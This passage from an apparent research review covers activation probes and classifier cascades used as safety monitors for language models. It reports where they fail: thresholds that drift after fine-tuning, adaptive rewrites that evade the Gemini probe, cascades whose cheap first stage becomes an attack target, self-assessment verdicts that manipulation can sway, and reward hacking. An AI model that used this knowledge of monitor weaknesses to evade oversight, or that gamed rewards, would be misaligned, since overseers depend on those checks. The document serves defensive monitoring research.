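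*False Sense of Security* doesn't show which of these failures occurred, because it reports only accuracy and each outside dataset contains only one class. Accuracy on HarmBench is the true-positive rate at the old threshold, and accuracy on Dolly is 100% minus the false-positive rate. The Qwen2.5-7B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 0.5% of HarmBench and 4.8% of Dolly. Nearly all the scores from both datasets were below the threshold, and accuracy doesn't show how those scores were ranked, so the AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.95.

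The ranking may have suffered too. In nine of the 14 combinations, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench prompts. If the two sets of scores formed equally wide bell curves, with the harmful one centered higher, this couldn't happen at any threshold. But it could happen even with a good overall ranking if the Dolly scores were much more spread out. The test on cleaned prompts also leaves the ranking uncertain, because the harmful originals may have scored higher than their cleaned versions even though both crossed the threshold.

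Later studies found both kinds of failure. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes on five models had AUROCs of 0.996–0.999 on a broad test but only 0.701–0.860 on matched pairs of prompts. Error rates were still 23–33% after the researchers reset the thresholds using matched pairs, so the probes' ranking of prompts had itself worsened.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested malicious-prompt classifiers on datasets left out of their training and found evidence of misplaced thresholds. The best single threshold across these datasets was 0.01 instead of the usual 0.5, and it raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. That threshold was chosen using the test labels, so an operator could not count on finding it. Removing all the shortcuts identified in the study changed the average AUROC by only 0.001. The classifiers could apparently use other features instead, so removing known shortcuts may not stop a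 classifier from relying on others.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) trained five kinds of probe on 28 of its 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. On some datasets none of the probes did well, and on one they all scored below 3%. The paper attributes these extreme failures to a drift in the scale of the scores. AUROC could confirm this, but it can't be computed for most of the datasets because only seven contain both classes.

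### A portable direction without a portable threshold

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 20 regulatory domains, such as data protection and healthcare, and tested its ranking and threshold separately on all the others. Mean AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, and no pair of domains fell below 0.79. The thresholds were less reliable. One set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7% in another, but at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs. Gao found a similar problem with agents, where a threshold set for at most 10% false alarms gave a rate of 18.67% on the test data.

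The direction may carry over between domains because it doesn't depend on their rules. Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from each case or replaced it with one from another domain, and detection did not become significantly worse in any of the 20 domains. When they left only the rule and removed the case description, detection became much worse in 19. The direction seems to detect a general sign of wrongdoing, which is similar in privacy and finance. The fast guard models they tested, including one that received the policy as text, were also insensitive to the rule, and only step-by-step reasoning avoided this problem.

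Sadhu and colleagues report that a word-count classifier with no access to the policy reaches an AUROC of 0.982 on DynaBench. This is another reason to doubt that a high DynaBench score means a detector applies the policy, including in the whitening study. The whitening method did not learn from DynaBench, though, and may not have relied on the same words.

Transfer was much worse when Sadhu and colleagues left out a whole dataset instead of one domain. They fitted a direction to ten pooled sources of compliance and safety data and tested it on an eleventh. The mean AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for a direction fitted to the test source itself. A classifier based on word counts also averaged 0.728, but the two differed widely on individual datasets. The direction scored higher on the main compliance dataset (0.783 against 0.523) and lower on legal questions (0.549 against 0.865). A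 direction fitted without any of the safety datasets, or without any of the compliance datasets, scored about chance on the kind left out.

### When the direction rotates

The model can change as well as the texts. Developers can turn a *base model*, trained only to predict text, into a chat model through further training. They can also turn it into a reasoning model by *distillation*, which here means training it on reasoning written by a stronger model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines whether a probe trained on the base model still works on the chat and reasoning models made from it.

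The study used the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, which share much of their alarming vocabulary. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. The probe was a logistic regression on the average activation over a prompt's last eight tokens, and it was always tested on types of prompt missing from its training data. Tsatsos then applied the base model's probe unchanged to each successor model.

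The study also computed each model's *safety direction*, the difference between its mean activations on unsafe and safe prompts, and measured the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled model: angle, AUROC change | Chat model: angle, AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, −0.003 | 33.6°, −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, −0.011 | 24.2°, +0.017 |
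| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, +0.003 | 17.4°, +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, +0.010 | 17.1°, +0.006 |

A rotation of 35° sounds large, but it costs little in ranking. Suppose that each class forms a round cloud with the same spread in every direction, and that the two means are d standard deviations apart. Along a direction at an angle θ to the line between the means, the gap shrinks to d cos θ while the spread stays the same. The AUROC is then

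AUROC = Φ(d cos θ / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. Since cos 35° ≈ 0.82, a probe 35° away from the best direction keeps 82% of the gap, or 1.71, and its AUROC should be about 0.89. The base model's probe actually scored 0.897. At 90° the gap would vanish and the AUROC would be 0.5.

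On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is in directions the probe doesn't read, but treats this as exploratory because it rests on four model families. Distillation also rotated 38 control directions, built from unrelated labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by comparable amounts, so the rotation is not specific to safety.

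A second test used prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark of excessive refusals. Changing the model again made little difference, shifting AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.053. Changing the prompts had a much larger effect. Even on the base models, AUROC was only 0.669–0.840, and the probes' advantage over a text-only classifier shrank from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20.

The thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because the probes scored those prompts lower. At their default thresholds, the base models' probes caught 59–81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of those benign prompts. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test with only ordinary instructions would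 have missed these false positives.

### Probes that go stale

Smaller updates can do more damage than these results suggest. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and applied them after 12 routine updates. Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, or with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model. The probes covered four targets and six layers, giving 2,520 comparisons over repeated training runs.

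Quantization lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of comparisons, while LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% and QLoRA in 54%. About one in seven probes fell below 0.70 after either kind of fine-tuning. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with drops this large in 57% of comparisons across all updates, compared with 8% for a probe trained on XSTest. AUROC understated the damage at strict thresholds. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but the share of targets they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points.

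The information usually survived. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. An operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map A from the new activations x to the old ones, and gives the old probe Ax instead of x. This regained at least half the lost AUROC, a lenient standard, in all 111 cases that needed repair. The study has a single author and covers two models, and its many comparisons share layers, data and updates, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would.

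Duan's results partly agree with Tsatsos's, because both found that XSTest probes were fairly stable. Tsatsos used the training data to choose the best layer, while Duan included layers where a probe might be more fragile. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that XSTest probes became clearly less accurate after fine-tuning on refusals, though not after quantization alone.

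In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), continued training reduced probes to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps. Undoing a rotation corrected only about half of the drift, and the rest required a map that also changed lengths and angles. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for harmful behaviour moved between fine-tuned models performed above chance in all 30 pairings, but a monitor needs to do better than that. An operator can't tell from the type of update alone whether a probe still works, so even light fine-tuning calls for a new test.

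### Text the monitored model did not write

Researchers often train probes on replies or reasoning that another model wrote, because such text is easier to produce and label. A probe for the monitored model's own conduct may therefore learn from text unlike anything that model would produce. A probe for the topic of a user's message avoids this problem, since the monitored model doesn't write those messages in deployment either.

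There is little direct evidence on how much this matters. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes on synthetic reasoning about dilemmas and tested them on 35 real cases. The probes could not predict the outcome before the model began to reason, but they could detect its decision as it reasoned. The writer of the synthetic text had seen examples of the model's reasoning, so probes trained on less faithful imitations might do worse on real cases. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) studied language models that answer questions about activations, a different method from linear probes. Replacing web text with the monitored model's own writing in part of their training raised their average score modestly, from 0.244 to 0.274.

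### Why some studies report good transfer

Other studies report much smaller losses than *False Sense of Security*. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues kept a high AUROC on outside datasets. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) trained a detector on one safety dataset at a time and lost only 4–8 points of F1 on others. Its detector uses seven numbers to summarise how a prompt's activations change from layer to layer, so it may learn fewer quirks of its training dataset. Similarly, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) found that probes restricted to a few directions derived from the model's personas generalised better than probes on the full activations.

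Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. A shift that affects all scores equally doesn't change AUROC, but it can make accuracy at a fixed threshold collapse. Studies that report AUROC would therefore tend to show better results even if the probes were the same. The choice of metric can't explain all of the disagreement, since AUROC also fell sharply on the matched pairs in *The Entanglement Wall*.

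The harmless half of the test set matters at least as much as the harmful half. When Tsatsos tested the same probes on the same toxic prompts, AUROC was 0.944–0.998 against ordinary instructions and 0.669–0.840 against benign prompts that sound harmful. A study could therefore report excellent or mediocre transfer for the same probe, depending on which harmless prompts it used. The first range is relevant to a general chatbot, where most messages are unremarkable, and the second to a service for security researchers or doctors.

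The evidence that more varied training data helps is mixed. Sadhu and colleagues' mean AUROC on unseen datasets rose from 0.556 with ten training pairs in total to 0.707 with ten from each source, but the second training set was also about ten times as large. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, not probes, and found that more diverse training reliably helped with some failures, such as scheming, but had little effect on others or made them worse. In *Latent Undertow*, even training on 28 datasets did not prevent severe failures.

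How the data vary may matter more than how many sources they come from. If each source supplies only harmful or only harmless prompts, adding sources gives a probe more styles to associate with a label. McKenzie and colleagues used matched pairs of situations, which made the subject a less useful clue to the label. Other differences can remain, and Kramár and colleagues found that a shift from short to long inputs was enough to make some probes fail. None of these tests involves an adversary, but Sadhu and colleagues note that research has shown activation monitors can be evaded.

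## Probes in production systems

Most public information about probes in production comes from the companies that build them. These companies usually report results on their own test sets and rarely on live traffic. The most complete account is the study by Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed the probes Google DeepMind deployed against cyber misuse in Gemini.

### A cyber-misuse probe for Gemini

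The probes read activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash and score only the user's input. Kramár and colleagues trained them on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, and tested them on prompts from different sources to imitate the distribution shifts that a deployed probe would encounter.

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| *Harmless* | |
| Ordinary short prompts | Coding requests from a Google product not used in training |
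| Short security questions | Legitimate requests, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked |
| Multi-turn security questions | Synthetic conversations that never turn malicious |
| Ordinary long prompts | Coding requests padded with code repositories, over 900,000 tokens on average |
| *Attacks* | |
| Short attacks | Requests that security experts labelled as harmful |
| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic conversations that start innocently and escalate |
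| Long attacks | Harmful requests placed before, between or after code repositories |
| Known jailbreaks | The short attacks, altered by published methods |
| Adaptive rewrites | The short attacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories |

To compare monitors by a single number, Kramár and colleagues averaged the error rates eᵢ with weights wᵢ:

weighted error = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weighted error gives false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions a weight of 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of misses on a set of attacks. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so a monitor that often interrupts ordinary users would do more harm than one that misses some attacks. The researchers first gave misses a weight of only 1, but this led to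 extremely high miss rates. They set each probe's threshold by minimising the weighted error on validation data, which contained no long prompts.

The weights are a judgement about what errors cost. A company that serves security professionals would probably want to raise the 2.

### One request in 900,000 tokens

A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. The dilution in the earlier pooling example gets worse as prompts get longer. Suppose that a probe scores each of the 200 tokens in a harmful request at 3 and each token of ordinary code at −1, and that the monitor raises an alarm above 1.5. With 1,800 tokens of code around the request, the mean is

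(200 × 3 − 1,800 × 1) / 2,000 = −0.6

and with 899,800 tokens of code it is −0.999, almost the same as for code alone.

Attention pooling delays the problem. If the learned weights favour each token of the request by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, the request gets 94% of the total weight in the shorter prompt but only 3% in the longer one. An *exponential moving average* avoids dilution altogether. It updates a running score at every token,

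mₜ = ½sₜ + ½mₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the score of token t, and the monitor takes the highest value that m reaches. Five tokens into the request, m has risen from −1 to about 2.9, however much code surrounds it.

| Pooling | Request alone | In 2,000 tokens | In 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | −0.6 | −0.999 |
| Attention | 3 | 2.8 | −0.87 |
| Highest moving average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

But a longer prompt also gives the moving average more chances to cross the threshold by accident. Suppose the scores of code tokens vary independently around −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The moving average then exceeds 1.5 at about 7.5 positions in a million. This threshold would flag fewer than 1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts, but nearly all harmless 900,000-token ones. Averaging over ten tokens reduces the noise enough that accidental crossings practically disappear, and a 200-token request is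 still long enough to fill the window.

Real token scores aren't independent, but the results of Kramár and colleagues follow the same pattern.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Adaptive rewrites missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
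| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.17% | 1.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.42% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.41% | 41.76% | 3.71% |

The two linear probes are trained the same way but pool scores differently at run time. Switching to the moving average nearly eliminated missed long attacks, but the probe then flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and raised its flag rate on harmless multi-turn conversations about security from 8% to 75%. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the plain attention probe missed most of the attacks in long prompts and raised no false alarms there, as the example would predict, although they describe it as prone to false alarms on such prompts.

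The probe they selected for further experiments combines attention with short windows. A small neural network first transforms each activation. Ten attention heads, each with its own learned weights, then average the token values vⱼ within every window of ten tokens:

window score = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

The probe uses the highest score from any ten-token window. Each score depends only on the tokens in its window, so the rest of the prompt cannot dilute it. A related design, MultiMax, has each head use its single highest-scoring token instead of a window. One version with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

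An attention probe trained directly on long prompts performed slightly better than the selected probe, but cost 22 times as much to train because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. It tried about 2,500 designs, independently found one similar to MultiMax, and produced a probe with a weighted error of 2.53%.

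Running an attention probe on a long text needn't be expensive, since the monitor doesn't have to store earlier tokens. It keeps a running average A and the total weight so far, and updates A when a new token with value v arrives:

A ← A + β(v − A)

Here β is the new token's weight divided by the total weight, including the new token's. The computation grows linearly with the length of the text.

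This comparison may understate how well linear probes can perform. When Kramár and colleagues tried their probes on public classification tasks, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached about 0.95. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. Even with better training, though, averaging across tokens would still dilute the signal from a short request.

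### Do the probes beat the language models?

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes, a version of the selected probe that takes each head's highest token at run time, outperforms all the language models they tested. But their results table gives it a weighted error of 2.50%, which is better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's but not Flash's or Pro's. The version of the paper published in January 2026 contains the same table and claim.

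The claim doesn't hold under the earlier weights either. With misses weighted at 1, the probe named in the claim scores 0.95%, slightly worse than Pro at 0.94%. Two other probes with rolling windows lead at 0.87% and 0.88%. The introduction's more modest statement that the best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro fits the results better. Applying the stated weights to the nine published error rates does not reproduce these totals, so they should be treated with some caution.

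The selected probe and Flash, though described as "comparable", also have quite different strengths. The probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.7%, but Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks and adaptive rewrites as the probe did. Some test sets also seem small. Nearly all the published rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests 231 prompts, although an appendix lists 1,718. The probes have a much clearer advantage in cost, as they are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models.

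### A cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues also tested cascades, which use two thresholds, t₀ and t₁, on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ t₀, the prompt passes as harmless;
- if t₀ < s < t₁, the language model decides;
- if s ≥ t₁, the monitor flags the prompt.

A cascade of a probe and a language model can make fewer errors than either makes alone. One example has six prompts, a probe that would use a threshold of 0 on its own, and a language model that makes one mistake.

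| Prompt | Probe score | Truth | Probe alone | Language model | Cascade with t₀ = −1, t₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | Harmless | Right | Wrong | Right |
| B | −3 | Harmless | Right | Right | Right |
| C | −0.5 | Attack | Wrong | Right | Right |
| D | 0.5 | Harmless | Wrong | Right | Right |
| E | 2 | Attack | Right | Right | Right |
| F | 5 | Attack | Right | Right | Right |

The probe alone makes two errors, on C and D, and the language model alone makes one. The cascade makes none and sends only C and D to the language model. It works because C and D score close to the probe's threshold, while the input that the language model gets wrong scores far enough from it that the probe's correct answer stands. If the language model had also misclassified C, the cascade would have too.

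To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues first send every prompt to the language model. They then reassign prompts to the probe from either end of the score range, always choosing the end where the error grows least per call saved. In the example, reassigning A reduces the error. This procedure finds the lowest error available for each number of calls to the language model.

The average cost per prompt is roughly

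cost = c_probe + f × c_LLM,

where f is the share of prompts that the language model has to judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the lowest error came from consulting Flash on about 8% of prompts, although an appendix puts the share at 3%. Consulting it less often still gave a lower error than Flash alone at around a fiftieth of the cost. The differences are within the error bars for most settings, and the researchers drew the curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is. Large savings are more certain than gains in accuracy.

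Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They also give no alarm or miss rates from live Gemini traffic, so their study shows how they built and chose probes for production but not how well the deployed probes work.

### Reusing the guarded model at Anthropic

Anthropic started with separate classifiers and looked for ways to make them cheaper to run. Its Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, are language models trained on synthetic examples to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A written "constitution" sets out which content they should allow or block. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%.

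In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether a classifier could reuse some of the guarded model's own computation. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. One probe averaged over all tokens. Another was trained the same way but took the highest exponential moving average at run time. A *suffix probe* read the last token of a short question, added after the prompt, about whether the prompt was harmful, much like the prompted probing at OpenAI. They also retrained copies of the model's last layer as a classifier that shared the model's earlier layers.

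They measured performance by AUROC over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with those rates on a logarithmic scale. This gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%, which suits a monitor that must raise few false alarms. The table compares the results with those of separate classifiers of different sizes. It lists the compute each method uses as a percentage of the compute used to run the guarded model.

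| Method | Illustrative cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential, so the compute figures for the two plain probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one.

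The moving average did much better here than in the Gemini study. The two tests used different harmless examples, and Kramár and colleagues included prompts with close to a million tokens, where taking a maximum is most likely to cause false alarms. The best pooling rule may depend on the product's traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues also built cascades with the largest classifier as the second stage. They used a single threshold, so the first stage could clear a prompt or pass it to the second stage, but could not block it. The moving-average probe and the retrained layer worked best as first stages, and cut computation by more than a factor of ten with little loss in performance.

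This kind of cascade gives attackers a new target, the probe, because a prompt it scores as harmless never reaches the stronger classifier. The test included 2,500 prompts that people had written to attack Claude 3.5 models, but those people had no access to the probes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call for testing the probes against direct attacks before anyone relies on the results.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

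Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) included such attacks in their study, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and a stronger stage judges what the probe flags as suspicious. They developed the system in steps, and the figures for each step help show what the probe contributes.

The previous system judged prompts and replies separately, so attackers could disguise a reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. An *exchange classifier* reads both together. Attackers found two serious vulnerabilities in it over 226,000 queries, compared with 13 over 695,000 queries for the older system. At the older system's rate, they would find two or fewer in 226,000 queries about one time in five, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of an improvement. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more.

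Adding a smaller language model as a first stage, along with newer models and engineering improvements, reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4. The smaller model cost about a third as much as the second stage, which saw only 10% of traffic. The first stage therefore accounted for

(1/3) / (1/3 + 0.1) = 77%

of what remained, and replacing it with an almost free probe was the obvious next step. This alone would make the system about 4.3 times cheaper. The final system was 8 times cheaper, so some of the saving must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from passing on fewer exchanges.

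The probe monitors replies as the model writes them, which complicates training. A label applies to a whole exchange, but an exchange that ends in dangerous instructions may begin with harmless small talk. If every token carried the label "harmful", the probe would learn to raise the alarm at the small talk. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the probe's score over the last M tokens during training,

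z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σₖ (w·xₜ₋ₖ + b), for k = 0 to M − 1,

so that one odd token could not decide the verdict. They also used a loss that concentrates on the tokens most relevant to the verdict, which leaves the probe free to score a harmless opening as harmless. The activations x can come from several layers joined together, whereas the Gemini probes used one.

In the finished system, the second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate language-model classifier. Together they resisted attacks better than either did alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes. This use of probes doesn't depend on their needing little compute.

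The new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers, and used 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The 0.05% comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which a monitor scores real traffic without acting on it. It includes any real attacks that were flagged, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of exchanges, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed.

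Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%, which agrees with the other figures. The original system added 23%, an exchange classifier that uses 50% more computation than that would add about 35%, and a fortieth of 35% is about 0.9%.

Evidence on misses comes from more than 1,700 hours of human attacks, which produced no method that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a demanding test. The probe's designers ran it on the whole system, so it does not show how the probe would have performed alone. Experts outside the bounty programme used considerable effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, which had no probe.

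### Filters in daily use

User reports of false alarms are a useful check on company figures. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off the filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic describing these filters as separate AI systems that extend its earlier classifiers to more subjects. When the filters detect a request about cybersecurity or biology, for example, an older model answers instead.

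Anthropic calls them separate systems, so the protein question is weak evidence about probes in particular. But it shows why a flag rate measured on one model and one set of weapons topics may not hold when a company widens the coverage and tightens the thresholds.

A filter can also fail because nobody turned it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case, which a more accurate classifier would not have prevented.

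### Probes during training

Goodfire, the vendor behind the Rakuten system, also describes using probes to provide rewards when training a model by reinforcement learning. This builds on evidence that activations carry signs of hallucination that the model does not act on. The probes run on a frozen copy of the model instead of the one being trained. According to Goodfire, this lets training continue at scale without the model learning to evade the monitors.

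This is a vendor's claim about its own method. The frozen copy gives only partial protection. It stops the model from earning rewards by rearranging its activations, since the probes never read them, and it avoids the drift that made other probes stale after fine-tuning. But the frozen copy reads text that the trained model writes, so the model could still learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Checking for that would require a measure of accuracy that played no part in the reward.

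Other researchers have used probes to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* applies linear classifiers to sparse-autoencoder features to estimate, token by token, whether a reply shows signs of reward hacking. This could allow a monitor to raise an alarm before the reply is complete.

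It is less clear that a probe beats simpler checks. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, learned arithmetic from a scoring program with a deliberate bug. Probes detected the hacks almost perfectly, but so did basic checks such as searching the output for certain strings. The model learned only crude hacks, so the experiment could not test the subtle cases in which a probe might help most. For agents, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* concludes that activation scores alone are not enough to reduce reward hacking, because the risk also depends on whether the environment can be exploited.

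### When the model judges its own conversation

In October 2026, Anthropic described a monitor that needs no probe. After Claude replies, it receives a hidden instruction to assess the conversation, including its own answer. This *self-assessment* can include the type of harm, the reason for the flag, its priority and whether Claude refused, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. The monitor has run on a large part of Claude's traffic since June. It doesn't block anything, and Anthropic still uses its existing real-time safeguards.

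The method takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to add a short verdict. A report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, gives Anthropic's figures as about ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% extra computation. Using a language model to judge conversations no longer has to double the computation, or even increase it by a quarter, which weakens one of the main arguments for probes.

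On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures come from Anthropic and measure agreement with that classifier. If the classifier caught 80% of all harmful conversations and flagged no harmless ones, both monitors would flag 62% of all harmful conversations (0.78 × 0.80). Self-assessment might also catch some that the classifier missed, but we can't tell how many from the 78%.

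| | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| When it judges | While Claude writes | After each reply |
| First step | A probe on the activations | A short written verdict |
| Extra computation | About 1% | Under 2% |
| Reported alarms | 0.05% of traffic flagged | 1% false positives |
| Purpose | Blocking | Later review |

The alarm rates can't be used to rank the two methods, because they come from different traffic and cover different harms. They also reflect different purposes. A 1% false-positive rate may be acceptable when an alarm only adds a conversation to a review queue. If each alarm interrupted a user, the same rate would cause about 20 times as many interruptions as a 0.05% flag rate.

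Self-assessment has a clear advantage over probes when the harm is new, because a probe depends on its labelled examples. According to Prothom Alo, when researchers removed certain examples of fraud and cyber attacks from the training data, Claude still caught 90% of those threats. Self-assessment also gives reviewers a reason and a category instead of only the number they get from a probe.

Probes are still more independent than self-assessment, though perhaps only slightly. Self-assessment relies on the model being judged, so a user who has manipulated Claude's reply may also have manipulated its verdict, since both depend on the same conversation. Business Today notes Anthropic's warning that the system may miss harm when users deliberately try to evade it. A probe doesn't rely on the model's own verdict, but rewording alone can fool it too, as the Gemini probe's 42% miss rate on adaptive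 rewrites shows. The results of Constitutional Classifiers++ suggest using both probes and self-assessment, provided that their mistakes differ as much as those of the paper's probe and text classifier did.

The strongest remaining argument for probes is speed. A probe can score each token as the model produces it, so a dangerous answer can be stopped partway through. A verdict written afterwards can't withhold text the user has already read. Speed matters even more for agents, which may have sent an email or deleted a file by the time they assess what they did.

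## From a probe score to a usable alarm

A monitor that can stop an agent halfway through a task will sometimes stop one that is doing nothing wrong. Operators need to know how often this will happen at the threshold they choose, but AUROC doesn't measure that because it averages over all thresholds. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a single-author audit by Gao, examines this problem for activation monitors in four settings. None of them met the audit's requirements for a usable alarm.

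### How many alarms are right

The ratio of right alarms to false ones depends on three numbers:

right alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × (TPR / FPR)

Here π is the share of target cases in the traffic, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Gao's combined monitor of activations and text caught 64.2% of high-stakes inputs at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose a monitor with these rates checks a million requests, including 1,000 violations. It would catch 642 violations and flag 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so about 1.3% of its alarms would be correct.

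The false-positive rate in Gao's test was only 0.66%. At that rate, the monitor flags 6,593 harmless requests, and about 9% of its alarms are correct. But the published rates are all multiples of 1/302, so the 0.66% probably represents two false alarms among 302 harmless cases. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate would then run from about 0.08% to 2.4%, and the share of correct alarms could be anywhere from 45% down to 3%. Half of the alarms would be correct if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.064% and the detection rate stayed the same.

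AUROC does not depend on π. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for errors in tool calls, describes this as an advantage when comparing models that make errors at different rates. But AUROC therefore does not measure what fraction of alarms will be correct, so the study also reports the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing scores π instead of 0.5.

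### A good ranking that catches little

Suppose that every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks. A threshold that flags 7% catches every attack.

*Beyond AUROC* reports almost exactly this pattern in a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts. On Llama-2, the detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for a family of attacks that append a string of odd characters to a request. It caught 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. If the scores had formed two equally wide bell curves with the same AUROC, the detector would have caught about 73% at the lower rate. The attacks share a template, so it isn't surprising that their scores bunch together.

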